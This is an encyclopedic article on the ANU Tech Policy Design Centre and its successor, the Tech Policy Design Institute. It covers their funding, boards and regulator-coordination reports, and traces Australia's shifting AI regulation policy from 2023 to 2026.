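# The ANU Tech Policy Design Centre and Australian AI governance

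## From university centre to independent institute, 2021 to 2026

The Tech Policy Design Centre (TPDC) was a research centre at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra. Its staff studied how governments make rules for digital technology, including artificial intelligence, and advised officials and companies on how to improve them. Johanna Weaver, previously Australia's chief cyber negotiator at the United Nations, led the centre from 2021 until the university withdrew its funding in late 2024. In January 2025 she and two colleagues launched an independent not-for-profit think tank, the Tech Policy Design Institute (TPDi), to continue its work.

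The two bodies matter to Australian AI policy because the country has chosen to govern AI mainly through existing laws, an approach set out in the government's National AI Plan of December 2025. This divides responsibility for AI among many ministers and regulators. The centre's two main reports, in 2022 and 2023, covered how they should split the work and keep one another informed. The institute has since turned to how far Australia can shape its AI future. Its *Expanding AI Sovereignty to AI Agency* (2026) presents a method for rating a country on 103 AI capabilities.

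Neither body has ever had any formal power, and ministers may ignore outside submissions, testimony and research. In Australia's federal government, ministers decide policy, cabinet takes the larger decisions, and parliament passes any laws needed. Departments advise ministers, draft proposals and run consultations. Independent regulators, such as the eSafety Commissioner for online harms, enforce the laws within the powers parliament has given them. According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the centre's first report compared this system to a community garden, with politicians and policymakers as the landscape architects, who set the boundaries and choose the tools, and regulators as the gardeners. Outsiders mostly contribute during consultations, when a department invites written submissions and usually publishes them. The Tech Policy Design Centre's submission to the review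 of the Online Safety Act was number 148. Parliamentary committees also hold inquiries and question witnesses, sometimes tensely. Brookes (2026), in *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing*, reported that at an October 2026 hearing of the joint committee on AI, the deputy chair demanded to know why Walsh, an AI professor who had publicly wished for harder questions to US executives, had not supplied the committee with any. Research can also reach legislators through other people. Bennett Moses (2024), in *Answers to Questions on Notice*, attached both of the centre's reports to the material she sent a New South Wales inquiry into AI.

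### A negotiator's centre

Weaver began as a commercial litigator and then became a diplomat. In a late 2021 interview with auDA, which administers the .au internet domain, she traced her interest in technology to the argument in Lawrence Lessig's *Code 2.0* that people can remake technology to work differently. She had picked up the book towards the end of her first posting. She went on to lead the foreign ministry's Cyber Affairs Branch, alongside Australia's first ambassador for cyber affairs, according to Policy Forum's profile *Johanna Weaver*. Her term at the UN ended in June 2021.

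The UN talks concerned how existing international rules apply in cyberspace, so the negotiators clarified and extended old law more than they wrote new law, and they could make progress only if all 193 countries agreed. Weaver used a similar method at the centre, starting from existing institutions and bringing government, industry and civil society together to look for a design they could all accept. This is a sensible way to get a proposal heard, but it tends to favour proposals that no powerful participant strongly dislikes, which matters when the participants include the companies being regulated.

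ANU announced the centre in 2021 with four themes: people, power, democracy and data. AI was not yet a separate theme. iTnews reported in *ANU to set up a tech policy design centre* that the university had a building in mind but no opening date. In InnovationAus' *Former diplomat to head ANU tech policy centre*, Weaver warned against "techno-utopian visions of the future" and promised to design policy jointly with business, government, civil society and academics. Her examples, drawn from that week's news, included police use of COVID check-in data and technology-facilitated abuse of women.

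That vagueness may be one reason later accounts disagree about when the centre began. In its February 2024 announcement, ANU Reporter, the university's magazine, dated the start of a pilot to September 2022. How's *Tech Policy Design Centre proves its worth to ANU* gave the same month, and Canberra Daily's *ANU makes tech policy research centre permanent* gave only the year. Women Love Tech's *Professor Johanna Weaver* dated the centre's opening to 2021.

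The centre started in 2021, before its supposed start date of September 2022. ANU announced the centre's first report in *Major report calls for new tech regulation model* (2022), published on 12 May 2022, four months before that date, and later listed the report among the highlights of the pilot. The auDA interview introduced Weaver as director of a newly established centre, with a podcast due in mid-December 2021. Her guest on the first episode the Tech Policy Design Centre released was Paul Fletcher, then communications minister, who lost that office at the May 2022 election. September 2022 may mark an internal change of status or funding, but ANU has not explained the date.

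### Permanent for less than a year

During these years most of the centre's money came from the university. Giggacher's *New kit to deliver better tech policy* described it as "an ANU strategic initiative" and announced a kit of principles and procedures for designing technology policy. The centre would develop the kit with the Digital Technology Taskforce in the Prime Minister's department and the Tech Council of Australia, the industry's main lobby group. Microsoft sponsored the first report, and a Microsoft director of corporate affairs praised it in the university's announcement, ANU Reporter's *Major report calls for new tech regulation model*. The company had an obvious interest in the report's subject, which was who should regulate technology firms, but sponsorship does not show that Microsoft shaped the findings. They drew on interviews with 32 senior people and a comparison of 14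 jurisdictions.

On 7 February 2024, ANU made the centre permanent, housed it in the College of Law and announced a new advisory board (ANU 2024). The university reported strong demand from government and industry. The centre was to expand its research and write Australia's first dedicated technology policy curriculum.

On 3 October 2024 the vice-chancellor, Genevieve Bell, wrote in ANU's *VC's staff update* that the university's council had ordered a cut of 250 million Australian dollars in recurring operating costs over 15 months. Press reports have generally called the 250 million a deficit, but in Bell's message it is the savings target, although ANU had run deficits for several years. Bell also assured staff that all 42 schools, centres and institutes in the academic colleges would survive the restructure. She did not list them, so it is unclear whether the Tech Policy Design Centre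 was included. Within weeks the centre's staff learned that it would close at the end of the month. Capital Brief made the decision public in *ANU axes tech policy centre as financial troubles bite*. Weaver called the closure the "end of a chapter" and said the work would continue elsewhere.

The centre's permanent status did little to protect it, most likely because of how it was funded. *Funding cuts rip through ANU innovation initiatives*, by Brookes, links the closure to a cut in innovation funding, a discretionary pool that ANU had long used to support new projects. The cut totalled 55 million dollars across many projects. It seems that the centre gained permanent status in February 2024 while its funding stayed discretionary. A body that depends on one funder's discretion can close for reasons unrelated to its work, and nothing in the record suggests that ANU closed this one over its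 quality or its opinions.

### Who pays for the institute

Weaver launched the institute in Canberra on 20 January 2025 with Zoe Jay Hawkins, who had worked in government, academia and large technology companies, and Sunita Kumar, an entrepreneur. *Meet the Women Shaping Tech Policy in Australia* (Issa, 2025) listed Weaver as chief executive, Hawkins as chief strategy officer and Kumar as chief operating officer.

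The new body replaced its single patron with a pool of contributors, the Tech Policy Design Fund. Startup Daily's *Atlassian and government back tech policy think tank after ANU cans it* (2025) listed the federal departments of Finance and of Industry, Science and Resources, six technology companies (Atlassian, Microsoft, Salesforce, Adobe, Amazon and Apple) and the Australian Computer Society (ACS), the professional association for technology workers. Information Age's *Government and tech leaders back new think tank* gave a similar but shorter list. ACS, one of the funders, publishes Information Age. Neither outlet reported how much each contributor gave. Weaver also spoke of philanthropic and charitable support, though neither outlet named a foundation among the contributors.

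She defended the arrangement by arguing that mixed funding "safeguards our independence by preventing capture by any single group". After what happened at ANU, spreading the risk was prudent, and an institute with nine known backers can risk displeasing one of them. But the safeguard depends on how much each backer contributes. It would be weak if two of them provided most of the money, and outsiders cannot tell whether they do because the amounts are not published.

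The protection also works only against a funder acting alone. Six of the nine are technology companies, which compete with one another but share an interest in how heavily Australia regulates their industry. The institute also takes money from the industry department, which ran the government's consultations on AI rules and so helped write the policies the institute assesses. A promise about the mix of funders does not settle whether a contributor may see drafts or choose topics, or whether the institute would publish a finding that all its backers disliked. None of this is evidence that anyone has distorted a conclusion, but it does mean that readers have to judge the institute's independence by each report it publishes.

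Australian think tanks have few other sources of funding. In the October 2026 podcast episode *What are think tanks for?*, Lim spoke with the head of one think tank and a former prime ministerial chief of staff about a national shortage of philanthropy that leaves think tanks heavily reliant on government. The episode covered ASPI, a strategic policy institute whose research has come with disputes over partisanship and independence, and China Matters, which did not survive. Industry money reduces the reliance on government but adds a reliance on industry.

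### Regulators and an Atlassian executive on the board

In February 2024, the advisory board had nine members. Julie Inman Grant was the serving eSafety Commissioner, and Rod Sims had chaired the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission. David Masters was head of global policy at the Australian software company Atlassian, and Kate Pounder had until recently run the Tech Council. Tobias Feakin was a former ambassador for cyber affairs, and Brett Solomon directed the digital rights group Access Now. The other three held senior posts at ANU or at CSIRO, the national science agency.

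A board like this was useful to a centre that mainly studied how regulators and ministers work together. Inman Grant and Sims knew from experience where one regulator's powers stop and another's begin, and which reforms a department would resist. Published documents seldom cover these matters. Members that senior can also get a report read. Solomon's presence and Sims's record as a regulator gave the board some counterweight to industry.

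The drawback is clearest in Inman Grant's case. The Commissioner was on the centre's advisory board when it made a submission to the government's 2024 review of the Online Safety Act, which gives her office its powers. Advisers do not normally approve submissions, and there is no sign that she was involved in this one. Even so, a reader would discount the centre's praise for her office, and a researcher at the centre might hesitate to recommend that parliament reduce the office's powers.

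Most of the group followed Weaver out of the university. Inman Grant, Sims and Solomon became special advisers to the institute, as did two newcomers from abroad, the former Taiwanese digital minister Audrey Tang and the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen. Pounder, Feakin and Masters joined the institute's board. Masters's role changed substantially, because he had previously advised a centre that answered to ANU and now helped to oversee an organisation that his employer funded, with no university to separate the two.

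### Podcast, courses and meetings

Much of the work at both bodies has been bringing people together and explaining policy to them. The podcast has lasted longest. Fletcher's episode covered topics from online trolling to encryption and the gaps in policymakers' own knowledge. The show moved with Weaver to the institute under the name *Tech Mirror*, and its largest project so far is a five-part series on Australia's minimum age for social media, covering the harms, the politics, the law, its implementation and what should follow. Inman Grant's office enforces that law, so the difficulty over distance applies here too. A March 2026 episode, listed in the Tech Policy Design Institute's *Tech Mirror* feed, brought together five Australians who had attended the AI summit in India, including the chair of the campaign group Digital Rights Watch, a co-director of a university institute on technology,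 Masters of Atlassian, and someone who worked for the Tech Policy Design Institute.

The courses fared less well. Weaver complained that people came to technology policy by accident, from law or some other field, because nobody taught it. She planned a pilot for April 2024, with four short professional modules that year and four the next, and perhaps a master's degree later. She wanted public servants, technology companies' government-relations staff and engineers in the same classroom, working on a live issue. In one exercise, students would play the role of government or industry in setting Australia's policy on misinformation. The centre closed between the first four modules and the second four. The idea survived, and at the institute's launch ACS said it would support professional development courses for policymakers.

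The centre helped to launch the Parliamentary Friends of Tech Policy, a group for members of parliament interested in the subject. It also contracted with auDA to organise a showcase event, which the university recorded as ANU's *Tech Futures 2024*. That agreement made auDA a paying client as well as an ally. Events like these help researchers and officials get to know each other, which is useful when a minister's office wants advice quickly, but they are weak evidence of influence because good attendance shows only that people came.

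Weaver remains the institute's public face. She and Hawkins represented it in a long interview with Stilgherrian (2026), recorded in March, and in June she presented its AI findings on *Insiders*, the national broadcaster's politics programme. By March 2026 Meredith Hodgman had joined as head of strategy. The institute has not advertised a headcount but appears to be small, since Weaver, Hawkins, Hodgman and Kumar carry out its public work.

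## Who should regulate technology: the reports of 2022 and 2023

The Tech Policy Design Centre counted 17 national regulators in Australia with some responsibility for digital technology in 2022. The competition regulator dealt with the market power of online platforms, the privacy regulator with personal data and the eSafety Commissioner with online abuse, so a company with one popular product could answer to all three. In April that year, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked publicly whether a single digital commission would work better than changing laws one at a time. The centre's first report, *Tending the Tech-Ecosystem* (Weaver and O'Connor, 2022), addressed the same question by comparing three options: a new regulator for all of technology, more skills and money for the existing regulators, and a mixture of the two.

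### What the interviewees wanted

In March 2022 the centre interviewed 32 senior people from 27 organisations, for about an hour each. Ten of the organisations were government departments, agencies or regulators. Most of the rest were technology companies, industry associations, universities and think tanks. The centre published the list of organisations but did not say who had said what, so that people would speak frankly. It also defined its frequency words. "Most" means all but one or two people, and "many" means 30 to 70 per cent.

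No interviewee supported a single "super" regulator. They objected mainly that technology is now part of nearly everything, so a technology regulator would end up regulating nearly everything. Moving the technologists into one body would also separate them from the competition lawyers and privacy specialists they need to work with. Regulators would still have to coordinate, but across a new boundary between technology and the rest of the economy. Interviewees preferred to strengthen existing regulators with more funding and closer scrutiny of how they use their powers.

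The interviewees agreed much less about who should hold new powers. All accepted that new technologies might require some, and several named particular uses of AI and driverless vehicles. But they were split between giving the powers to new specialist regulators and giving them to existing ones, and most thought it would depend on whether an existing body was a natural fit. The head of one regulator defended the specialist model, citing the eSafety Commissioner. The Australian Human Rights Commission, whose head took part in the interviews, had recommended a new AI Safety Commissioner in 2021. Someone could therefore reject a super regulator and still want a separate regulator for AI.

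All interviewees also thought regulators need a deep knowledge of technology companies' business models, because these explain why a company behaves as it does. Many regulators and industry representatives said a recurring problem is that when a company says it cannot do something, regulators may be unable to tell whether it is technically impossible or the company just does not want to do it. For this reason, all interviewees wanted regulators to have access to independent experts, though they disagreed about how many experts a regulator should employ itself.

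The centre also compared 14 jurisdictions, and outside specialists wrote most of the overviews. None had a super regulator, but seven, including Australia, had a specialist regulator for at least one part of technology. Only China, Japan and South Korea had formal arrangements that brought regulators and policy departments together.

Weaver and O'Connor scored each country's coordination by adding the number of years its coordinating body had existed to a weighting for the type of body. China scored 20, Japan and South Korea 5, the United Kingdom 3 and Australia 1. The scores do not measure whether the coordination worked. Nine months later, the centre's second report listed the committee behind South Korea's score as "presumed defunct".

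### Seven bodies

From the interviews and the comparison, the centre designed a coordination model with seven parts.

| Body | Members | Meetings | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet committee | Prime minister (chair) and ministers with technology responsibilities, such as the treasurer and attorney-general | Quarterly | Sets priorities and decides on proposals for regulation |
| Coordination council | Heads of departments, agencies and regulators, with a full-time independent chair | Quarterly | Advises the cabinet committee and coordinates policy with regulation |
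| Policy board | Senior officials from policy departments | Monthly | Coordinates the work of departments |
| Regulation board | Senior officials from regulators | Monthly | Coordinates the work of regulators |
| Expert forum | 25 people from industry, civil society and consumer groups, on two-year terms | Monthly, midway between board meetings | Gives the boards outside views |
| Expert advisory panel | A database of Australian and foreign specialists | On call | Answers specific questions from any of the bodies |
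| Secretariat | The council's chair, a small permanent staff and officials on loan | Permanent office | Supports the other bodies, keeps a public register of policies and writes reports on request |

Only the cabinet committee could make decisions. The other bodies would advise and share information, and every department and regulator would keep its existing legal powers. The two boards would meet separately because regulators are supposed to be independent of the ministers whom departments serve.

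The centre modelled its proposed council on the Council of Financial Regulators, where Australia's central bank, Treasury and two financial regulators have long shared information without the power to bind one another. Labor members of a parliamentary committee on social media had already recommended a council of technology regulators on the same model, shortly before their party won the May 2022 election.

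Gilbert + Tobin admitted that the model was complicated but thought this made sense, given how many parts of government now deal with technology. But the table implies 44 scheduled meetings a year, and the council's chair was to attend all of them.

### The 2023 revision

The centre then consulted about 50 organisations in Australia and held further discussions in Ireland, the United Kingdom and Singapore. Its first question was how to simplify the model. The revised version appeared in February 2023 in Weaver and O'Connor's *Cultivating Coordination*, which also described the problem more fully. Australia already had at least 11 standing bodies for coordinating technology policy, but nearly all covered a single theme, such as data, skills or national security. Weaver pointed out in ANU Reporter that privacy, cyber security and digital identity each had a different minister, department and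 approval process, although a change to one affects the others.

The largest change the centre proposed was a ministerial meeting, rather than a new cabinet committee, to discuss technology proposals before they reached cabinet. The prime minister would chair it monthly, or whenever cabinet was about to consider a technology proposal. Ministers would look for conflicts between proposals and agree on who would carry out each one. The prime minister's department would then schedule related proposals for the same cabinet meeting. Cabinet and its existing committees would still make the final decisions.

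A single council below the ministers replaced the old council and the policy board. The head of the prime minister's department, rather than an independent technologist, would chair its quarterly meetings. This gave the council more authority inside the public service but made it less independent of the government of the day. Regulators would attend, but the council could not discuss enforcement action.

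The regulation board became an enlarged version of the Digital Platform Regulators Forum (DP-REG), which four regulators had set up in March 2022. The centre wanted to add the two main financial regulators and extend the forum's work from digital platforms to technology in general. A Tech Policy Coordination Office, preferably in the prime minister's department, would replace the secretariat. It would run a public register of current proposals, discussion forums and a directory of experts. Anyone could attend the forums, unlike the earlier 25-seat body, and the office would pay a daily allowance to some participants from universities and civil society, but not to company representatives.

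In InnovationAus' *Catalysing a new era of an Australian tech policy*, Weaver argued that a "tech czar" would only create new silos and that her model would be largely cost-neutral. The centre expected the office to need new money only for its head. Departments would bear most of the cost by lending staff for two years at a time while still paying their salaries, and by sharing the office's running costs.

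Suppose the employment minister wants employers to tell job applicants when software screens their applications, after complaints that a popular tool marks down people with career breaks. The department would enter the proposal in the public register, where it would see that the Attorney-General's Department is already consulting on automated decisions and privacy. The coordination office would hold a forum for employers, software sellers and job seekers, and the department would use the expert directory to find someone who can test such tools for bias.

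At the regulators' forum, the privacy regulator explains which duties it could enforce, and the competition regulator considers whether sellers have made misleading claims about fairness. The council tries to combine the two departments' plans into one set of duties. At the ministerial meeting, ministers agree on a lead minister and send both proposals to cabinet together. Parliament then passes any law, and each regulator enforces its own part.

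The example also shows two weaknesses in the model. The Human Rights Commission handles complaints about discrimination, the central issue here, but it was not among the six proposed members of the enlarged forum and could take part only by invitation. The model also has no rule for settling a disagreement between the two ministers, so it depends on the prime minister having the time and interest to settle it.

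### How strong the evidence is

Microsoft sponsored the first report, co-funded the second with ANU, and took part in more than one interview. Its director of corporate affairs, Belinda Dennett, reviewed the first report before publication and spoke at its launch. Microsoft had a lot of access for a sponsor with a direct interest in the subject.

Microsoft's funding does not appear to have shaped the main finding, since Smith had floated a central commission and the centre recommended against it. Influence on smaller points is harder to rule out. For instance, no interviewee spoke in favour of prescriptive rules, but a sample with fewer companies might have included someone who did. The centre said it kept full control of its research and conclusions. It also had approval from the university's ethics committee and used anonymous reviewers.

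The choice of interviewees matters more than the sponsorship. A super regulator would probably have taken staff and powers from existing regulators, and it might have been a stronger opponent for large companies. Neither the regulators nor the companies had much reason to ask for one, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it first appears. The interviewees included critics of the industry, such as Reset Australia, which campaigns for tougher rules on digital platforms. The later consultation added two digital rights groups, but neither round included a trade union or a consumer organisation. Weaver and O'Connor called the interviews "representative, but not exhaustive" and offered the wider consultation as a test. However, that consultation asked people how to improve the model, not whether a different approach would be better.

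Even complete agreement would not show that coordination produces better regulation. The most useful evidence on this is a case study of American biotechnology that Jensen Sass, an ANU researcher, wrote for the first report. In 1984 the US government drafted a plan to regulate biotechnology through five existing agencies and a coordinating committee. The agencies applied the draft inconsistently, companies looked for the most lenient route, and one agency sometimes approved what another had forbidden. The final version, in 1986, named a lead agency wherever a product fell under more than one. Coordination seems to have needed a clear rule about which agency was in charge. The centre's model has no such rule for regulators whose powers overlap.

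The centre described coordination as a stepping stone and accepted in the first report that Australia could later merge regulators if results failed to improve. But it would be hard to tell whether they had improved, because the centre's measures of success included "regulatory certainty" and a good international reputation, with no numerical targets.

Rod Sims, the former head of the competition regulator, raised a different objection at the 2022 launch. According to How in *Regulation*, Sims warned that an industry that insists on being different invites special rules. Weaver replied that technology was unique only in the way that every sector is. She argued that regulators had spent decades learning how construction or finance worked and were just starting to learn about technology.

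### The design kit and the Treasury submission

The centre also tried to improve how officials and companies work together within the existing system, through a set of online guides called the Tech Policy Design Kit. Riley described the first three modules, launched in 2022, in *Tech Policy Design Kit gets a workshop test run*. One set out principles for technology policy, another explained the policy process, and the third explained subjects such as AI, quantum computing and semiconductors in plain language.

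Weaver wanted the kit to solve a timing problem. Officials often misunderstood a technology when they began drafting, and companies joined in so late that they could only adjust the details. She was thinking particularly of small Australian firms without lobbyists. She planned further modules on which department does what and on how technology companies raise money. The kit was easier to put into use than the coordination model because it needed no cabinet decision. Its effects are harder to trace, because they would mainly be in early drafts and conversations that outsiders never see. Riley also dated the centre's founding to September 2021, which suggests that the September 2022 date in later accounts is a mistake.

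In February 2023 the centre submitted its findings to the Treasury, which was consulting on the competition regulator's proposals for new rules on digital platforms. The Tech Policy Design Centre's two-page *Submission to Digital Platforms* (2023) relied entirely on the two reports. The centre wrote that the research overwhelmingly favoured strengthening existing regulators, and it recommended the revised coordination model, which it published six days later.

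The submission gave Treasury information about who might enforce new competition rules but little about whether Australia needed them, and it took no position on the proposed rules. It did not mention that Microsoft had helped pay for the research, although the reports did.

### What the government adopted

DP-REG is the easiest part of the model to check, because it already existed and publishes its membership. The four regulators based it on a similar British body and announced it when the centre was about two-thirds of the way through its interviews, so the centre cannot take credit for creating it.

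The government has not enlarged the Digital Platform Regulators Forum (DP-REG) as the centre recommended. In its 2026 work program, DP-REG still had four members: the competition, privacy and communications regulators and the eSafety Commissioner. It also still dealt only with digital platforms. Its terms of reference exclude cyber security, impose no binding duties and leave each member to pay its own costs.

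But the forum has become more formal. MLex's *Australia's digital-platform forum endorses permanent role* (2025) reported that the forum's members backed the competition regulator's recommendation to make it permanent. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital platform regulators forum's adopted memorandum of understanding formalising operation* (2026) reported that the four regulators signed an agreement on working together on 17 June 2026. DP-REG explained that they may share information where the law permits and coordinate their responses to new risks, while each keeps its own functions. Their joint work includes a published paper on multimodal foundation models, general-purpose AI systems that handle several kinds of material, such as text and images.

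These steps fit the centre's general advice, but the regulators had their own reasons for taking them, and neither the work program nor the announcement of the agreement mentions the centre.

It is harder to tell whether the government adopted the ministerial meeting, the council and the coordination office, because much of cabinet's work is confidential and the government could have adopted an idea under another name. But DP-REG's members were supposed to sit on the council, and their 2026 plans mention neither a council nor an office, which suggests that the government had created neither. An earlier decision also went against the centre's advice. Masters noted in *The art of executing effective technology policy* that two technology taskforces had moved from the prime minister's department to the industry department. The centre wanted coordination to sit at the centre of government, because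 an ordinary department has less authority over the others.

An anonymous reader commented on Masters's article that powerful ministers run their departments in isolation and would never accept shared rules. That may explain the outcome better than any flaw in the research, because the model required ministers to reveal their plans to rivals early and gave them little in return.

Most of the people who have credited the centre had some connection with its work. Masters wrote in the same article that it had made "a big impact in such a short time", but he meant its contribution to thinking about policy. His employer, Atlassian, had taken part in the interviews, and he later reviewed the second report. Bennett Moses, who sent both reports to the New South Wales inquiry into AI, also reviewed the second report.

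## Australia's debate over AI rules, 2023 to 2026

The centre's two reports dealt with who should regulate technology. From June 2023 the federal government was also considering what the rules for AI should be, and it changed its position twice. In 2024 it proposed binding duties for AI in high-risk settings. In December 2025 it dropped that proposal and relied on existing laws. In 2026 it returned to binding rules, first for large data centres and then for the companies that build the most advanced models.

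The Tech Policy Design Centre took part in the early stages of the debate, but little of what it argued is on the public record. It sent parliament at least one submission on AI. Searches have found no readable text of that submission, or of any submission on AI law by the institute, though more material may exist. The two bodies' views on most of the decisions below are therefore unknown, and can't reliably be inferred from their general views on regulators.

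### Ten duties and three ways to legislate them

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources opened the debate with a discussion paper, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*. The paper drew more than 500 submissions, over a fifth of them from individuals, and hundreds of people joined town halls and roundtables. The department concluded that existing rules did not fully address the risks of AI. Many submitters wanted further limits on lawful but high-risk uses, and some protection against unforeseen risks from "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems.

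The Gradient Institute, a non-profit that researches AI safety and responsible AI, had criticised the paper on the second point. It argued that the proposed risk-based approach failed to address the new dangers frontier models pose to public safety, and would not match controls to the risks of each application.

In January 2024 the government accepted part of this criticism. In its *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*, it promised to consider mandatory safeguards for high-risk settings, because some harms there are difficult or impossible to reverse. This is the main argument for acting in advance, since court-ordered compensation for a wrongful decision is little help to someone who has already lost a home or missed a cancer diagnosis. The government left open whether it would amend existing laws or write a new one.

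A Senate committee then began an inquiry into the adoption of AI. The Parliament of Australia's *Appendix 1* lists the centre's submission as number 68 of 245 and its appearance at a hearing on 20 May 2024. Senator Fatima Payman asked the centre about a New York law on independent audits of AI systems, and it answered in writing on 17 June. She probably meant New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers to have an independent auditor test automated hiring tools for bias before using them. The appendix gives only the topic, so it does not show that the centre wanted such a law in Australia.

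The centre was one of many contributors to that inquiry. Five other submissions came from ANU or its staff, and Genevieve Bell, ANU's vice-chancellor, gave evidence on the same day. Seven of the nine organisations that later funded the institute also made submissions, including Microsoft, Amazon and the industry department. Even if the committee had adopted one of the centre's ideas, it would be hard to show where the idea came from.

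In September 2024, before the committee reported, the government published its proposal for mandatory guardrails. Organisations that develop or deploy high-risk AI would have to:

1. set up and publish an accountability process
2. manage risks
3. protect their systems and control the quality of their data
4. test models before release and monitor them afterwards
5. allow meaningful human oversight
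6. tell people when they are dealing with AI or its output
7. let affected people challenge decisions
8. share information with other firms in the supply chain
9. keep records that outsiders can check
10. show through a formal assessment that they comply.

The department proposed to treat a system as high-risk either because of its use, as in hiring or health care, or because it was a general-purpose model whose uses nobody could fully foresee.

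It also offered three ways to put the duties into law. Under the first, parliament would write the duties separately into existing laws, such as employment and privacy law for software that screens job applicants. Under the second, a framework law would define the duties and "high-risk" once, and existing regulators would apply them through their own laws. Under the third, an AI Act would cover the whole economy, probably with its own regulator. The first option is the easiest to fit to each industry but the most likely to produce inconsistent rules. The third gives one set of rules but may duplicate existing ones.

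The centre's 2022 finding in favour of existing regulators fits the first two routes better than the third. It does not rule out the third, because the interviewees' objection to a super regulator did not extend to a regulator for AI alone. Searches have found no submission from the centre to the consultation on the guardrails, which closed on 4 October 2024, in the centre's last month.

Per Capita, a progressive think tank, argued for the third route. Its *Submission to the proposal for mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024) called for an AI Commissioner under a new AI Act and a list of the specific activities that count as high-risk. Per Capita wanted AI regulation to benefit most Australians, not just the large companies that make the models. A commissioner covering the whole economy could follow one product from banks to hospitals, while an existing regulator would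 see only the part it regulates. A small business could also use the list to check whether the law applied to it.

One good reply is that a commissioner for the whole economy would share nearly every case with another regulator, which was close to the interviewees' objection to a super regulator. Another is that a fixed list goes out of date quickly, although parliament could let a minister update it. Per Capita's proposal would still have settled who was responsible for problems that no existing regulator considered its own.

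The Senate committee also favoured a dedicated AI law when it reported in November 2024. The Australian Government (2026) did not respond until April 2026. In its response, it thanked everyone who had made a submission or appeared at a hearing. These thanks covered the centre but do not show whether its evidence mattered.

### Looking for gaps first

By mid-2025 ministers were paying more attention to what AI could do for the economy. Middleton (2026), in *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time*, described a meeting on productivity that the treasurer held in August 2025 with leaders from across the economy. The head of the prime minister's department told them that the government had at first tried to ban public servants from using personal AI accounts for work.

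That same month the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, called for a pause on the guardrails. In an interim report, *Harnessing data and digital technology*, it argued that the government should first finish looking for gaps in existing law. The commission said Parliament should pass AI-specific rules only if it could not adapt an existing law and a rule covering all technologies would not work.

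The argument against a second set of duties for AI is that most harms from AI are already illegal when people cause them by other means. A company that misleads customers breaks consumer law whether it uses a chatbot or a brochure. New duties would add costs for companies that already comply, and might discourage them from using AI. One completed review, by Treasury, supports this view. It found that consumer law provides the same protections for AI as for other goods and services, with only minor points to clarify.

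But a law can cover a harm and still be hard to enforce. A rejected job applicant may not know that software made the decision, and a regulator may be unable to find out why the software rejected them. Several of the guardrails, such as keeping records and informing users, would have made existing laws easier to enforce. The government had also reported gaps eighteen months earlier, so supporters of the guardrails could reasonably question why it needed more time to look for them.

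Gradient Institute (2025) made a different objection in its reply to the Commission. It accepted that the Commission's approach can work for conventional technologies, including some forms of AI, but argued that advanced AI is different because its abilities develop unpredictably, it has no single purpose, and scientists don't understand well how it works. Searching existing laws for gaps works best when people already know what the technology will do. Otherwise, the government first needs specialists who can study the models, which is the argument for building national capacity in AI safety.

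Uncertainty, however, leaves open the question of whether to legislate. If nobody knows what models will be able to do in two years, a detailed law written today may regulate the wrong thing. But companies continue to release models while governments wait for better knowledge, and specialists who find a danger can do little about it unless someone has the power to make a company act. Gradient's argument is strongest as a reason to combine broad duties to test models and report problems with a public body able to understand the results.

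Searches have found no statement from the Tech Policy Design Institute on the proposed pause.

### The plan without guardrails

In late November 2025 the government announced an Australian AI Safety Institute. On 2 December it published the National AI Plan, which left out the mandatory guardrails. The plan keeps existing laws as the foundation of regulation and leaves each regulator responsible for AI in its own area, as set out in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*. The government kept the option of new laws if existing ones proved inadequate.

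Under the plan, the AI Safety Institute studies "upstream" risks, which come from what a model can do and how its developer built it. It also helps regulators deal with "downstream" harms, which affect people once someone uses the system. For example, if the institute finds that a new model readily helps users write convincing scam messages, it can warn the consumer regulator and share the test results, but the regulator decides whether anyone has broken the law. Regulators in turn tell the institute about gaps they find in the law. The plan gives the institute no power of its own to fine a company or stop a release.

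The plan therefore followed the Productivity Commission's order of work and also met the demand for more technical knowledge. Others had campaigned for the safety institute more visibly than Weaver's organisations. Information Age named the Business Council of Australia and the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering among those calling for one. Good Ancestors Policy and Harmony Intelligence had answered a senator's question about the institute's funding and structure in August 2024. No evidence found so far connects the centre or the Tech Policy Design Institute to the decision.

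The centre may more plausibly have influenced the government's reliance on existing regulators, which was the centre's main recommendation in 2022. But the government adopted only part of that recommendation. The centre wanted regulators to have more money, more technical staff and a formal system of coordination, while the plan's chapter on safety offers them mainly advice and shared information. The chapter cites outside research but does not mention the centre or its successor. The Productivity Commission, the government's official adviser, had also argued for relying on existing laws four months earlier. This evidence shows only that the government's decision partly matched the centre's advice.

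The government moved away from the centre's model for outside advice, which included open forums and a directory of experts. It used a temporary group of experts while preparing the guardrails but later abandoned its plan for a permanent expert advisory body. The safety institute can supply some of the same technical knowledge, but its staff work for the government and are less free to criticise it in public.

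### The return of binding rules

Seven months after the National AI Plan, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced national standards for AI in a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July 2026, with legislation due in early 2027. The law firm Baker McKenzie called the speech a significant shift from the plan's approach. *From Principles to Power Points*, by the law firm Clayton Utz, described a bargain in which Australia would welcome investment in frontier AI but attach conditions to it.

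These standards have a different purpose from the 2024 guardrails and would do little for a person harmed by an automated decision. Their firmest requirements are for the large data centres where companies train and run AI. Operators would have to pay for new power supplies, put more electricity into the grid than they take out, and limit their water use. Albanese also promised stronger protection for artists and writers whose work companies want to use to train AI.

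He also set up an Office of AI in his department, with immediate effect. The office's task, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*, is to coordinate the design of the standards across government, bring together ministers' work and "unlock AI training in Australia".

Of the government's decisions on AI, this is the closest to the centre's coordination model. In 2023 the centre proposed a coordination office, preferably in the same department. But the Office of AI covers only AI and has its own policy to deliver, whereas the centre wanted an office that would help other departments with theirs. There is also no evidence that the government acted because of the centre's recommendation. Neither the department's description of the office nor the two law firms' accounts of the speech credits the centre, and prime ministers often move a subject into their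 own department when they want quick results.

On 20 July the government added five priorities for AI consumer safety:

- a digital duty of care
- a second round of privacy reform
- AI safety at work
- a review of consumer law, covering "surveillance pricing", in which shops use personal data to set prices, and AI agents that buy on a customer's behalf
- a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies.

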